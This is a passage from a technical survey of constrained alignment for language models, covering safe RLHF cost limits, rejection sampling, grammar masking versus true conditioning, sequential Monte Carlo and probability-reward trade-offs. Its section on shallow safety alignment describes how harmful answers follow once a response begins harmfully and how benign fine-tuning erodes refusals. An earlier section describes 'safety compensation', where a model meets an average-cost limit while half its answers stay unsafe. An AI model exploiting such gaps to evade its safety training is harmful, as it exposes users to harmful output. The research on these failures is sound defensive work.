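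When costs can be negative, a model can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful answers, because extreme caution on harmless prompts can offset them. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". If a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although half its answers are unsafe.

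This happened in practice too. Applying Safe RLHF to a small Llama model from Meta lowered the average cost of its answers from 7.51 to −6.92, well below the limit of zero, but only 76.74% of the individual answers met that limit.

Peng and colleagues' remedy is to count only positive costs, so that a safe answer contributes nothing and can't offset an unsafe one. The average of these costs is zero only if every answer is safe, which restores the constraint that Dai and colleagues started from. With this change, 91.46% of the Llama model's answers met the limit, and the average reward for helpfulness rose slightly instead of falling. The cost model that produced these percentages was also used in training, so they may be too high. When GPT-4 judged safety, on a partly different set of prompts, it rated 68.60% of the answers as safe, against 45.91% for Safe RLHF. The methods rank in the same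 order under both measures, but neither comes close to guaranteeing safe answers. Peng and colleagues also capped the penalty weight, because it would otherwise keep growing as long as any violations remained.

A later method does come with a limited guarantee. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a model with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost, then test it on held-out prompts. They use the costs of its answers to calculate an upper bound on the true average. If the bound is over the limit, the procedure returns no model. The developer sets an acceptable risk of passing an unsafe model in advance, for example 5%.

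"Unsafe" here still refers to the average cost. Suppose the costs of 1,000 held-out answers follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. The 95% upper bound on the mean is −0.24, so the model passes if the limit is zero, even though 46% of its answers have a cost above zero.

Most later work still limited the average cost but changed how to enforce that limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) again relaxes a limit on the cost of outputs to a limit on their expected cost, and it stresses the memory and computation Safe RLHF needs to train three models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the model's weights frozen and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

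### Discarding invalid answers

Rejection sampling means drawing answers from the reference model until one passes the check. It blocks every violation the check can catch. Korbak and colleagues describe it as the simplest way to simulate an aligned model by changing only how a model generates text.

The accepted answers follow the filtered model's distribution exactly. The first draw is a particular valid answer y with probability π0(y). The first draw fails and the second is y with probability (1 − A) π0(y), and so on. These probabilities sum to π0(y)/A, which is the filtered model's probability for y. This procedure differs from best-of-n selection, which draws a fixed number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

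The drawback is the number of attempts, which averages 1/A. The divergence can be at most the natural logarithm of 1/A, so a ceiling of 13.8 nats corresponds to an average of about a million attempts.

A real system has to limit its number of attempts. If A is 0.01, the chance of finding nothing valid is 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500. When the system finds nothing valid, it has to return something else, such as a refusal.

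### Training first and discarding afterwards

Rejection sampling also works on a trained model. If training has reached the tilted distribution and 90% of answers are valid, discarding the invalid ones gives exactly the filtered model. This takes 1.1 attempts per valid answer on average, even if sampling from the reference model would have taken a million. A real trained model only approximates the tilted distribution, so some valid answers will be too common and others too rare.

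Kim and colleagues built a method called GUARD on this combination, and argue that something like it is unavoidable. They prove that for some language models and some quick checks, no ordinary language model can reproduce the filtered model. For example, a reference model might write a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and the check might accept only correct solutions. The filtered model can then produce only puzzles that have solutions. A language model that matched it could be used to tell quickly whether any such puzzle is solvable, which most computer scientists believe no quick method can do. The proof concerns specially constructed cases. Kim and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that an exact match is usually impossible for everyday constraints too.

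GUARD therefore trains a model to approximate the filtered model, using the forward KL, and then rejects whatever fails the check. The remaining error splits neatly in two:

KL(filtered ‖ trained) = KL(filtered ‖ output) + log(1 / acceptance rate)

"Output" is the distribution of the trained model's answers after the invalid ones are removed. The first term on the right measures how distorted those answers are, and the second measures how many attempts it takes to get a valid one. Neither term can be negative, so training that reduces the left-hand side lowers the upper limit on both.

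In the first test, a Google model with two billion parameters had to write 30 tokens that included the string "amazing". Without training, it succeeded once in 435 attempts. After training on a budget of 800,000 samples, it succeeded in 41.6% of attempts. By a rough count of samples alone, the training saves more than it uses after about 1,850 successful texts. In the second test, GPT-2 had to give a happy ending to a story with an unhappy opening, and training raised its success rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

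Kim and colleagues also tried asking for the word in the prompt and discarding texts that left it out. This gave a high acceptance rate with no training, but the texts differed noticeably from the filtered model's. The word "amazing" clustered near the beginning, whereas in the filtered model's texts it appeared almost anywhere. The prompted texts were also more alike, with an average similarity to one another of 0.488, compared with 0.365 for the filtered model and 0.372 for GUARD. Two systems can satisfy the same check every time and still write differently, and the share of valid answers doesn't measure that difference. Kim and colleagues got their best results by training the prompted model towards the filtered one.

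As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the method guarantees only that a text passes the check, which may not fully capture what the check is meant to measure. A program can check with certainty whether a text contains "amazing", but a happy ending was any ending that a sentiment classifier scored above 0.98. Errors in the check matter most when valid answers are rare. Suppose a check accepts every valid answer and wrongly accepts 2% of invalid ones. If half the reference model's answers are valid, about 2% of the accepted answers are invalid. If only one answer in a hundred is valid, about 66% of the accepted answers are invalid, because there are so many invalid answers that the few wrongly accepted still outnumber the valid ones.

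## How a constraint on the whole answer changes each token

A language model has to choose a story's first word long before anyone can check whether the ending meets a constraint. The tilted distribution still determines the probability of every token along the way. Deriving these probabilities shows what a model must learn to meet a constraint, and why blocking forbidden tokens as they come up produces a different distribution.

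### The optimum one token at a time

Let s be the text so far and v a possible next token. The probability of v after s is the total probability of all answers that begin with s followed by v, divided by the total probability of all answers that begin with s.

Write π0(s) for the probability that an answer from the reference model begins with s. Tilting multiplies each of those answers by exp(r(y)/β) and divides by Z, so their new total is π0(s) W(s) / Z, where

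W(s) = E[ exp(r(y)/β) | y begins with s ]

This is the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference model might complete s. Dividing the total for s followed by v by the total for s gives

π*(v | s) = π0(v | s) · W(sv) / W(s)

W(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales their probabilities. Apart from that rescaling, the optimum multiplies each token's reference probability by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations from that token. When the factors for every token in a complete answer are multiplied together, the intermediate W's cancel, leaving exp(r(y)/β) / Z, the factor in the formula for whole answers.

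W, the average of exp(r/β), can rank tokens differently from the average reward. Suppose β is 0.1, one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average reward is 0.5 for both, but W is 148 for the first token and about 11,000 for the second. The optimal model favours the second token because it can still choose later tokens that make the reward of 1 more likely. *Agentic Monte Carlo* uses the logarithm of W, which reinforcement learning researchers call the soft value function because it behaves like a softened maximum.

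With a yes-or-no check and β close to zero, W becomes proportional to the token's future validity, which is the chance that the reference model goes on to produce a valid answer after choosing the token. The filtered model's probability for a token is its reference probability times its future validity, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

### A probable token that leads nowhere

Suppose an answer can start with token A or token B.

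| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Future validity | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| Filtered model | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Blocking tokens only when they break the rule | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The reference model starts with A 90% of the time, but the filtered model does so only 9% of the time. A is allowed, but answers that start with it are less likely to pass the filter. Similarly, a poet who needs a rhyme avoids ending a line with "orange" because so few words rhyme with it.

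The shift is only partial at larger values of β. If the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, the optimum starts with A 78% of the time at β = 1, 59% at β = 0.5 and 14% at β = 0.2.

### Why masking is not conditioning

Much software needs a model's output in a strict format, such as JSON (a common data format) or a programming language. The usual way to guarantee this is masking. At each step, a program sets a token's probability to zero if no valid text could follow it, then rescales the other probabilities so they sum to one.

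In the example, both A and B can lead to valid answers, so masking leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. After A, masking then removes 99% of the probability, so the answer has to end in one of the ways that make up the remaining 1%.

If each opening has just one valid ending, the reference model gives the valid answer starting with A a probability of 0.009 and the one starting with B a probability of 0.09. Masking nevertheless produces the A answer nine times as often as the B answer. It therefore neither favors the more probable valid answer nor samples the valid answers in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model. Masking and the filtered model both give only valid answers, but masking diverges from the reference model by 4.16 nats and the filtered model by 2.31.

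In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in Mistral's open model Mixtral. When they asked for a string of zeros and ones ending with a 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. The share of strings ending with a 1 fell to 30%. Much of the drop occurred because the model started with 0 about as often as 1, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000.

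*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) applies the same grammar to a model that picks every digit by a fair coin toss. The grammar accepts 17 strings, all equally probable, so 00000 should come up one time in 17. Masking produces it half the time. Future validity is 1 after a first digit of 1 and 1/16 after a first digit of 0, which gives the correct odds of 16 to 1 against starting with 0.

Masking isn't always this harmful. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking matches the filtered model exactly when, at each step, all the allowed tokens have the same future validity. A ban on one rare word comes close to meeting this condition, because almost any next token leaves nearly the same chance of avoiding the word.

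They measured the error as a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.81 in the example with A and B. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the distance between the masked model and the filtered model was between 0.17 and 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. On strings of 16 balanced brackets it reached 0.996, so the two distributions had almost nothing in common. Without constraints, the model wrote a valid bracket string only about once in ten million attempts. Another of their tests on the same brackets gave a distance of 0.418, so the error depends heavily on the set-up as well as on the grammar.

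### How much the distortion costs

A distorted distribution does not necessarily make answers worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems, with answers in four formats. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Masking accounted for only 1.6 points. This result is somewhat more credible because D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick also worked on *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, which had presented the distortion as a serious problem.

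These tests have one correct answer per problem, so they can't detect most changes in the distribution. The distortion can matter even when every output is acceptable, for example if a program asks a model for 100 varied test cases or uses the frequency of an answer as a measure of confidence.

### Estimating what lies ahead

The obvious fix is to multiply each token's probability by its future validity, but that is usually too hard to compute exactly. Nie and colleagues show that for general grammars, computing it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a hard puzzle, even when the language model is trivially simple. Practical methods therefore estimate future validity or correct for its absence afterwards.

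Sequential Monte Carlo takes the second approach. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, keep several partial answers going at once, each with a weight that starts at 1. Every round has three steps:

1. Extend each partial answer by one token, using masking.
2. Multiply its weight by the share of the reference model's probability that masking left in place.
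3. If the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of partial answers in proportion to the weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.

Of 1,000 partial answers in the example, about 900 start with A and 100 with B. All keep a weight of 1 because masking removed nothing. At the next token, masking removes 99% of the probability after A and 10% after B, so the weights become 0.01 and 0.9. The answers starting with A then have a total weight of 9, and those starting with B have 90. A's share is 9/99, or about 9%, as in the filtered model. The average weight, 0.099, is also an estimate of the valid mass.

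The method is less reliable with fewer partial answers. Loula and colleagues mostly used ten. In the example, there is a 35% chance that all ten start with A, in which case reweighting can't bring back B. The correction also comes only when masking starts to remove probability. If that happens fifty tokens after the bad choice, most of the partial answers may already be on the wrong path.

When Loula and colleagues had a model turn questions into database queries, masking alone was 55.9% accurate, and reweighting the finished answers raised accuracy to 59.7%. They call the gains from reweighting modest compared with the gains from other parts of their system. On a task that required a formal description of a goal, masking alone reached 8.6% and the full system 41.9%, but the full system also ran simulations to test partial answers, which masking can't do. *Grammar Control for Language Learning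 with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same scheme with yes-or-no constraints and small models.

A more direct approach is to estimate, before choosing a token, the probability that the finished answer will be valid. One can have the reference model complete the answer several times after each candidate token and count the valid results. Twenty completions per candidate would easily distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.9. But if the probabilities are around one in ten million, as with the brackets, all twenty will almost certainly fail, and the counts won't distinguish the candidates.

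Park and colleagues reuse information from earlier samples instead. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with masking, which in effect treats the future validity of every allowed token as 1. After each sample, it records how much probability masking removed and lowers its estimates to match. For example, after producing 00000, it has recorded that almost none of the probability following a first digit of 0 is valid, so it chooses 0 less often. The estimates converge on the correct values, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that convergence can take thousands of samples even to begin. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) attributes the remaining distortion to ASAp's use of masking to produce each sample. Its method uses rejection sampling instead and records which beginnings have failed, so that it never tries them again. Its samples follow the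 filtered model exactly from the start.

The same idea works for graded rewards. *Agentic Monte Carlo* is meant for models that users can't retrain, such as those behind a commercial interface. It runs the model on a task many times, trains a small separate model to predict the reward still to come, and uses the predictions to decide which of several parallel attempts to continue. For simplicity, the small model predicts the ordinary average reward instead of the soft value that the theory requires. On three tests of agents, including online shopping and simulated science experiments, the method beat prompting alone. With enough parallel attempts, it also beat reinforcement learning on models whose weights were available.

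Reward training solves the problem by building the look-ahead into the model's own token probabilities. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during this training, rewards complete outputs, and applies a KL penalty measured from the original model. The mask guarantees the format, and training can teach the model to avoid openings that lead to poor endings.

### Where trained models differ from their reference models

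At the optimum, token probabilities differ from the reference model's only where W differs between the plausible next tokens, meaning that the choice of token affects how well the answer is likely to turn out. The changes should therefore cluster at the tokens that most affect the outcome. The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so we can measure how much each token contributes. In the example, the first token contributes 1.80 of the filtered model's 2.31 nats.

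Lin, Ravichander and colleagues looked for such points in real models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They had an aligned model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, that token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, they reported that 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three, slightly below the 7.8% implied by the Llama-2-7B averages.

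The tokens that changed most largely concerned style and safety, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". Facts mostly appeared where the base and aligned models agreed. When the answer to a question was "Chihuahua", the base model also ranked that word first, given the right start to the sentence. The differences between the models shrank as the answers went on.

These figures overstate how similar the models are. The base model always continues text that the aligned model wrote, and on its own it might have answered with another question. A token whose probability rises from 51% to 99% also counts as unchanged. Even with agreement at 77.7% of positions, the models' top choices differ at about 45 positions in a 200-token answer, and any of these differences could change the text that follows.

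The figures also don't isolate the effect of reward training, because all three comparisons start from a pretrained base model and two of the three aligned models had learned only from example answers.

A newer study, *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026), measures reward training directly by comparing the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR on mathematics. It compares the full probabilities at each position, not just the top choice. There was almost no change at over 98% of positions in the version trained with SimpleRL, the more restrictive method, and at over 83% in the version trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Training on example answers changed far more positions, so this sparseness isn't a general feature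 of fine-tuning.

The team then tested whether these few positions matter. They had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two differed strongly. With SimpleRL, replacing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy back to 8%. DAPO had improved the model much more, and it took about 280 tokens to reproduce that gain and 173 to undo it.

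The token-level formula predicts this pattern of large effects at a few forks and little change elsewhere. But the pattern doesn't show that the probabilities at those forks are optimal. DAPO's changes were also sparse, even though its objective has no KL penalty and so its optimum isn't a tilted distribution.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

The first few words of a model's answer often determine whether it refuses a harmful request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the chat version of Llama-2-7B 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a refusal phrase, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the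 phrase. For Google's base model Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both base models had evidently learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making a refusal's first few words more probable.

Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each request and measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at each token. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. A model that differs from its base mainly in those first tokens has little protection once a harmful answer has begun, whatever the cause.

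The exact optimum wouldn't usually behave this way. Under a yes-or-no reward, its log-odds of ending with a valid answer are 1/β higher than the reference model's at every point in the answer. At β = 0.1, an answer that has already started with A would still end up valid 99.6% of the time, compared with 1% under the reference model. The exception is an answer that can no longer earn the reward. W is then the same for every continuation, so the optimum continues as the reference model would. Whether it recovers from a bad start therefore depends on whether the reward is higher for answers that change course than for those that don't.

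Even where the reward favours turning back from a harmful start, training does little to teach it. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers don't start harmfully and then refuse. In reward training, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, almost none of them start badly. In the example, if a model starts with A once in 10,000 answers and then continues as the reference model would, learning the best way to continue after A would raise its objective at β = 0.1 by only about 0.00005.

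To supply the missing cases, they trained the Llama chat model further on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities. After this training, the divergence from the base model stayed much higher at later tokens than before. The rate of harmful answers fell in all of their adversarial tests, but was still 18% to 19% in two of them. Helpfulness fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

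Training can affect the later tokens of an answer more or less strongly, depending on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. It compared a staged training programme with standard direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The standard method still had some effect well beyond the opening, with average suppression of 3.3 between tokens 20 and 100, but the staged programme averaged 9.0 over the same tokens.

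Qi and colleagues also tried to protect the opening tokens when someone later fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Their training objective had a separate coefficient for each position, which plays the role of β. They set it high for the first five tokens and low for the rest, so the opening had to stay close to the aligned model while later text could change freely. Ordinary fine-tuning on conversation summaries, with no harmful data, raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the opening constrained, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

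## When probability and reward conflict

Training a model towards higher reward can raise or lower the probability of its answers under the reference model. If someone asks for the capital of France, the rewarded answer is also the likely one. In the example with five answers, the two most probable answers are invalid, so a model that learns the constraint has to write less probable text on average. The sign of a covariance determines whether the probability rises or falls.

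### The covariance criterion

Let λ stand for 1/β, so that λ is zero for the reference model and grows as the penalty weakens. When λ rises slightly, the tilted distribution shifts a little further from the reference model, and the logarithm of each answer's probability changes at the rate r(y) − E[r]. Answers that score above the current average become more common, and the rest become less common. For any property f(y) of an answer, adding up these changes gives

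d/dλ E[f] = E[ f · (r − E[r]) ] = Cov(f, r)

The covariance is positive if f and r tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. With f = r it is the variance of the reward, which can't be negative, so the average reward never falls as λ rises. With f = log π0 it gives

d/dλ E[log π0(y)] = Cov( r(y), log π0(y) )

The two aims conflict wherever this covariance is negative, because more reward then comes with less probable text.

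For a yes-or-no reward, the covariance is μ(1 − μ) times the gap between the average reference log-probabilities of valid and invalid answers. In the example, those averages are −1.744 and −1.386. Tilting doesn't change the relative odds within either group, so the gap stays at −0.358 and the aims conflict at every β. The model's average reference log-probability falls from −1.565 in the reference model to −1.648 at β = 1 and −1.744 in the filtered model.

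The constrained mode escapes this conflict. Answer 2 has a log-probability of −1.514, which is higher than the reference model's own average. A model that always gave answer 2 would write more probable text than the reference model and satisfy the constraint every time, but it would have no variety at all. In general,

E[log π0(y)] = −H(π) − KL(π ‖ π0)

so the average falls when the divergence from the reference model grows by more than the entropy shrinks. Between the reference model and the filtered model, the divergence grows by 0.693 nats and the entropy shrinks by 0.514, which accounts for the fall of 0.179.

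With a graded reward, light training can make a model's text more typical, while heavier training makes it less typical. Suppose a prompt has four poor answers with reference probability 0.10 each and reward 0, an ordinary answer with probability 0.55 and reward 1, and an excellent answer with probability 0.05 and reward 2. As β falls, tilting at first mostly replaces poor answers with the ordinary one, and the average log-probability under the reference model rises from −1.40 to −1.28. Once β is below about 1.3, tilting mostly replaces the ordinary answer with the excellent one, and the average falls towards −3.00.

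### Four cases

In the simplest case, the most probable answer is also the rewarded one. Suppose the reference model gives "Paris" as the capital of France 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over ten wrong answers. Rewarding correct answers raises the average log-probability from −0.56 towards −0.11. Here the constrained mode and the filtered model are the same, so training towards either gives the same result.

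In the second case, the constraint excludes the top answer but leaves plenty of valid ones. Asked for a fruit other than an apple, a reference model might still answer "apple" 40% of the time and name each of six other fruits 10% of the time. Filtering out "apple" lowers the average log-probability of the answers, measured under the reference model, from −1.75 to −2.30. This conflict is mild because the reference model already gives a valid answer most of the time, and a β of 0.56 is enough for 90% validity.

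Excluding the top answer doesn't always cause a conflict. Suppose the top answer has probability 0.30 and is invalid, two valid answers have 0.20 each, and thirty other invalid answers have 0.01 each. Filtering removes both the top answer and the thirty improbable ones, so the average log-probability under the original model rises from −2.39 to −1.61.

Valid answers can also be very rare, and reward and probability then conflict sharply. Suppose a user asks the model to decode a cipher whose solution is a string of unrelated words. The reference model gives the solution one time in a million and otherwise writes fluent but wrong sentences. The filtered model diverges from the reference model by the 13.8 nats already calculated for this valid mass, and β has to fall to 0.05 for the optimum to be right 99.8% of the time.

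Valid answers can be rare as a group even when each one is more probable than a typical answer. If a reference model almost always writes 300 tokens, its typical answer might have a log-probability of −150. One-sentence replies might turn up only once in a million attempts, yet each could have a log-probability of around −24 because it is short. A reward for brevity would then make the text far more probable on average under the reference model. The divergence from that model would still be 13.8 nats, because it is determined by the total probability of valid answers, whereas the covariance between reward and log-probability depends on how probable the individual answers are.

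In the last case, valid answers have a reference probability of exactly zero. Multiplying zero by exp(r/β) gives zero, so their probability stays zero for every β. A softmax never returns exactly zero, so this case arises only when something else restricts the reference model, such as a mask or a sampler that keeps only the 50 most likely tokens.

In practice, reward training is very unlikely to find an answer that has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the reference model. In theory, a reward of 1 and a β of 0.01 would make that answer appear more than 99.9% of the time. But the model learns from answers it has produced, and the chance that a billion samples from the reference model would include this one is about 10⁻³¹.

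### A trade-off across collections of text

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, argue that a conflict exists in every aligned model, even if better texts tend to be more probable. Their argument starts from the logarithm of the tilted distribution:

log π*(y) = log π0(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

If we average both sides over many texts sampled from π*, the left side approaches −H(π*) by the law of large numbers. Since log Z is also fixed, the average reference log-probability plus the average reward divided by β must be close to a constant. In the five-answer example at β = 1, that constant is the average score of −0.92 calculated earlier.

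The chance of missing the constant by more than ε is at most V/(Nε²), where N is the number of texts and V is the variance of log π*(y). Tan and colleagues prove that this chance shrinks exponentially with N for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They conclude that a collection of texts with a higher average reward must have a lower average log-probability.

They tested this on a version of Llama 2 7B trained for helpfulness, using the same reward model and reference model as in its training. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated two answers under each of 25 sampling schemes, for a total of 50,000 texts. The schemes combined five ways of excluding unlikely tokens with five temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities. They then resampled each scheme's texts to make 2,000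 large collections.

Across the collections, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93. Higher temperatures gave less probable text with higher rewards. Across individual texts, however, the rank correlation was +0.38, so more probable texts tended to have higher rewards.

Both can be true because the two correlations compare different things. Here is an invented case with two prompts and two temperatures:

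| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature: log-probability | −50 | −150 | −100 |
| Low temperature: reward | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| High temperature: log-probability | −70 | −170 | −120 |
| High temperature: reward | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Across the four texts, log-probability and reward have a correlation of +0.84, because the easy prompt gets text that is both more probable and better. Averaging over prompts removes that difference and leaves only the effect of temperature, which makes the correlation negative. This reversal is Simpson's paradox. Tan and colleagues identify the paradox in their results, but attribute the positive correlation to helpful text in the reference model's training data. A mixture of easy and hard prompts would produce the same pattern.

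### Does the theorem explain the trade-off?

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain the −0.93. It applies to collections drawn from the trained model itself. As these collections grow, each average converges to a fixed value, so large collections cluster around a single point instead of spreading out along a line. Averaging independent draws doesn't change a correlation, so the small differences that remain have the same correlation as single texts. If that correlation is positive for single texts, it is positive for collections too.

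Tan and colleagues also ran a simulation with 1,000 artificial "texts" and found correlations of −0.92 across collections and +0.43 across single items. But they deliberately built collections with a wide range of average log-probabilities, then measured the correlation only among those that met the theorem's condition. Selecting collections in which two numbers have a nearly constant sum guarantees a negative correlation between them.

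In the Llama experiment, the spread among the points came from changing the sampler. Each collection was so large that collections from the same sampler gave nearly identical points, so the 50,000 points amount to about 25, one per sampler. The theorem gives each sampler its own constant but doesn't relate the constants to each other.

The covariance criterion is more useful here. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give a matching formula for sharpening, which raises every answer's probability to a power α and rescales. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, although it works on one token at a time and so generally produces a different distribution. As α rises, the average of any property f changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the log-probability under the model being sharpened. For a model that matches the tilted distribution, the rate for reward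 is

Cov( r, log π* ) = Cov( r, log π0 ) + Var(r)/β

The last term is positive, so sharpening lowers the reward only if reward and reference log-probability have a fairly strong negative covariance among answers to the same prompt. Lower temperatures did lower the reward in the Llama experiment, so such a covariance may well exist for the one model and one reward model tested there, but the theorem does not imply that other models have it.

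Tan and colleagues give a separate derivation for samplers that only exclude tokens, assuming that the reference and trained models exclude the same ones. It doesn't cover temperature. They also found a correlation of −0.97 in a version of Mistral 7B trained by direct preference optimisation. This is weaker evidence, because they calculated the reward from the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. A text with a lower reference probability therefore gets a higher reward, unless the trained model's probability falls too.

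### Probable answers and correct answers

The sharpening formula also gives a practical way to look for conflict. At the reference model, sharpening changes the reward at the same rate as reward training changes the log-probability, because both rates equal the covariance between reward and log-probability. So if sharpening the reference model raises the reward, a little reward training will raise the log-probability of the answers.

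Zenn and Geiping measured how probability relates to correctness on six benchmarks. They tested Qwen and Olmo models with up to eight billion parameters and generated answers in eight ways. They used each model's own probabilities, so the results for a reward-trained model don't directly concern its reference model.

Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable answers were usually correct more often. The relationship was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where it was close to a straight line after the answers were sorted into ten groups by log-probability. Grouping removes much of the scatter, so the relationship looks stronger than it is for single answers. But among repeated answers to the same question, the correlation was often weak, and it was negative about as often as positive. A high probability can therefore be a sign that a question is easy for the model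 without helping to choose among its answers.

Changing the settings of a sampling method could nearly always make the answers more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Whether probability and reward conflict in reward training depends on how they correlate across answers to the same prompt, since the model can change its answers but not the questions. These results suggest that reward and probability often neither clearly agree nor clearly conflict when the reward is correctness.

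The clearest sign of a conflict came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as format rules. For base models, more probable answers were less likely to comply. Zenn and Geiping suggest that these models may have seen few examples of instruction-following, or may have trouble distinguishing answers that are likely in general from likely answers that break the rules. For the post-trained versions, the correlation was small but positive. This comparison is also across prompts, but it fits the earlier point that an instruction-tuned reference model's probabilities already reflect some of the wanted behaviour, so a format rule may conflict with them less than with a base model's probabilities.

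### When only one answer is right

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that how natural an answer sounds would affect a model's performance even when a task has only one correct answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that a simple procedure can solve, including a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places in the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length to make a second set, and then shuffled the words to make a third, even less probable set.

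GPT-4 decoded 51% of probable sentences correctly but only 13% of improbable ones. When reversing the order of a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time if it wasn't. Its errors were often toward more probable text. In one case it counted 30 letters when there were 29, and 30 is much more common in written text.

Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to the probability of the input given that output, times the output's probability as ordinary text. Only one output fits an enciphered input, so the first factor would determine the answer if the model had learned the cipher perfectly. A model that has learned it imperfectly also gives some probability to wrong decodings. Suppose the first factor favours the correct decoding over a wrong one by 1,000 to 1. The correct decoding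 is still favoured overall by 10 to 1 if the wrong one is 100 times as probable as text, but the wrong one is favoured by 1,000 to 1 if it is a million times as probable.

These models are old, and McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. They claimed that tasks with improbable answers are harder for language models, not impossible. Reward training for reasoning could have removed the effect.

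*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the latest direct replication, tested this on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did much better than earlier models on many tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, on all four tasks in this comparison.

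Task frequency mattered less than before. For example, o1-preview scored 100% when making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% on the much rarer task of using the second letters, though it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. So the near-perfect scores on the easier tasks did not show the full effect of task frequency.

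The exact optimum would produce a gap of this kind. A yes-or-no reward adds the same 1/β to the log-odds of a correct answer on every prompt, so it helps on hard prompts without making them as easy as the others. At β = 0.5, accuracy would rise from the reference model's 13% to 52% on hard prompts, and from 51% to 88% on easier ones. The gap closes only when both rates get close to 100%. OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training, so this may not be the reason for its errors. McCoy and colleagues suggest two other explanations: generating text may itself favour probable wording, and the model may tend towards lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-sounding answers. They propose giving models tools that don't rely on probabilities, such as a program that runs code, which would remove the problem for a cipher in a few lines.

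### Strong and weak reference models

Whether a KL penalty helps therefore depends on how good the reference model's probabilities are. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this for a task in which a model must find a path between two points in a network. The model writes the path one point at a time and earns a reward of 1 if the whole path is valid and 0 otherwise.

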